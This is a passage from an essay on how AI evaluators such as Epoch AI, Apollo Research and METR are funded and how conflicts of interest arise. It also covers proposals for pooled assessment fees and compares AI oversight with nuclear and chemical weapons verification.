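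Epoch AI depends mainly on one donor, Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists nine grants from it since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026 and $2.74 million for the data centre tracker. These grants make up about 96 percent of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount. They total about $47.8 million, roughly what all private donors together were giving to nuclear issues in a year.

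Several of these donors have had a stake in the companies under scrutiny. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, according to the Longterm Wiki. Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, as did Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences. Jaan Tallinn, who gave Epoch $600,000 in January 2025, led that round. A donor who invested in Anthropic because he worried about AI safety might sincerely want it watched, but he might also lose money if the scrutiny hurt the company. The rule on METR's website covers companies' employees and does not mention their investors.

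Epoch also does paid work for AI companies. It built a mathematics benchmark for OpenAI, evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, and ran a small pilot for Anthropic. It says it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, insists on editorial independence, and uses the profits to subsidise public research. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, so that it will have more money when its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but investors read Epoch's estimates of who has how many chips, so it would look more neutral if it held other investments.

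Apollo Research has moved furthest towards the market. In January 2026 it announced it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Apollo Research (2026) said it could not meet demand for its work at scale as a non-profit. The venture firm 50Y led its first investment round. A separate team is building tools to monitor AI agents, which Apollo wants to sell first to companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents.

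Apollo could therefore end up selling monitors to a company whose monitoring it also assesses. The most obvious danger is that it would be too lenient towards a customer. It could also be too harsh, because a report that a company's own monitors are poor would help advertise Apollo's. Apollo's main safeguard is that one of its three board seats is for an independent director who may put the mission above other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, holds that seat, and Apollo plans to add another if the board grows to six. Philanthropy still funds part of the research and governance work, but the announcement does not include how much AI companies pay for evaluations.

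### Separating the payer from the assessor

Credit rating agencies are the standard cautionary example of watchdogs paid by the companies they assess. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another. Several proposals would prevent AI companies from shopping around like this by having them pay into a common fund.

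Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggested that each leading company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. On the spending figures they used, the smallest and largest contributions would be

0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate those who had worked with one company for a set period. The companies can afford this. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, which is at least four times the larger contribution. But the plan relies on companies to join, and they could stop paying into the fund just as they can dismiss an evaluator.

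Kalkar and colleagues propose a law that would impose fees on AI companies. One body would decide which assessors are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would collect the fees. Assessors would bid for each job with a written plan, and a committee would pick one, mainly on competence. The company could object if it documented a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it could not choose a replacement. Payment would depend on following the plan, and an assessor would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeating doubtful tests, and neither the companies nor the original assessor could block a repeat.

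Their precedents support the parts of this design better than the whole. American public companies pay compulsory fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but the fees fund the supervision of auditors, and each company still hires its own auditor. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their products, but a public agency does the reviewing. The closest precedent is in Britain, where the financial regulator can appoint an outside reviewer and make the firm pay, though sometimes the firm appoints the reviewer. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board that hears appeals against its content decisions, but the board depends on Meta for more money.

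Two of the lead authors, Kalkar and Chowdhury, work for organisations in the AI evaluation field, which would gain from a compulsory market. That is a reason to check the details, and the most worrying one is speed. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. A process of bids, committees and appeals could take longer than that. The administrator could put assessors under contract in advance, but would then need another way to stop them from becoming too comfortable with a company.

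If a legal levy financed a fund for evaluators, they would no longer fear losing a customer, and unlike MacArthur's grants, the money would not end because a foundation had changed its strategy. The fund would not solve the problem of access, because Anthropic could still decide what METR sees even if the fund paid METR's bills. Friendships between evaluators and the staff they evaluate would also remain.

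Legislators have so far found it easier to approve AI evaluators than to pay them. In September 2026, California passed a version of SB 813 that lets organisations earn a state designation as AI evaluators. It does not require developers to use a designated evaluator, so a developer that wants an evaluation can still choose and pay its own evaluator.

### How AI differs from weapons as a thing to monitor

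Money and access would matter less if AI were easy to observe. An underground explosion shakes the ground in other countries, and sarin leaves chemicals in the soil for years. But someone can copy a finished AI model onto other computers without leaving anything a satellite could photograph.

Training the model is easier to see. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) calls a large training run a reasonably visible industrial event because it needs chips, power and coordination. He draws on a comparison by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large, stays where it is and has one use, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. A data centre is as conspicuous as a silo but has almost as many uses as a fermenter. AI therefore differs more from missiles than from weapons in general. Inspectors already face the problem of multiple uses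 when they have to decide whether a tank of chlorine is for purifying water.

Daley also expects computing power to become a worse guide to what a model can do. Developers learn to get the same ability from less training, and a model can gain new abilities by spending longer on each answer, without a new training run.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, is more optimistic about outsiders. She assessed which of 24 tools used by the nuclear inspectorate would work for AI. One of the most promising was the IAEA's database of public information, which automatically collects news, papers and social media posts twice a day for analysts to check. Researchers could build a similar database for AI without any company's consent. By contrast, she rated compulsory inventories of data centre hardware as unlikely for now, because no existing authority could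 demand them.

Her own account of the IAEA shows the limit of the idea. The agency catches discrepancies by comparing public information with what governments declare and what inspectors find. An AI database without declarations or inspections to compare against would mostly collect what companies had chosen to announce, along with some leaks.

Speed is a more serious difference. Outsiders took 15 months to notice the silos at Yumen, which were still there. An evaluator who took that long over an AI model might be describing something the company had already withdrawn. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require assessments of large developers every six months, which is frequent for a law but still slow compared with the industry. But Brundage and colleagues count governance and safety culture among the slower-moving parts of a company, and suggest checking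 those periodically while using software to monitor the rest. They would also attach conditions to each finding, so that it expires when the facts behind it change.

Companies, not governments, hold most of the secrets in AI, which makes some of a watchdog's work easier. A company sells its product to strangers, employs people who can resign, and has to answer subpoenas and tell investors about its risks. No chief executive has the immunity that Assad had as a head of state. But a company also has competitors, so evidence that would reassure the public may help a rival. Daley also points out that the same cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and a government may then want secrecy as much as the company does.

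Daley thinks these pressures feed one another. Suppose the United States and China agreed to declare every large training run. Inspectors checking a declaration would want records of how a data centre used its chips, but those records would also show how a laboratory trains its models. Fear of spying would lead each side to hand over less. Opponents of the agreement would then cite the missing evidence as a reason for doubt and demand closer inspection, which would revive the fear of spying. Better analysis software could make this worse, because it would extract more secrets from the same records. Daley's example involves governments, but Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence fit the first half of the pattern, in which concern about secrets reduces the evidence available.

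Outsiders also have few agreed limits to check AI companies against. The seismologists had a 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, and the investigators in Syria had a ban on chemical weapons. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI, and notes that most existing standards predate such systems. The Midas Project has had to check OpenAI's conduct against the company's own rules.

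The limits on weapons were less clear than they can seem. Iran did not yet have to open Natanz to inspectors when the pictures appeared, and for a decade American officials misjudged whether Soviet tests complied with a limit that both sides accepted. Governments also bargained over how much checking to allow. In early 1963, during talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on a complete test ban, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could say how often they might mistake an earthquake for a bomb, but not how many mistakes a government should accept. The treaty that the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.
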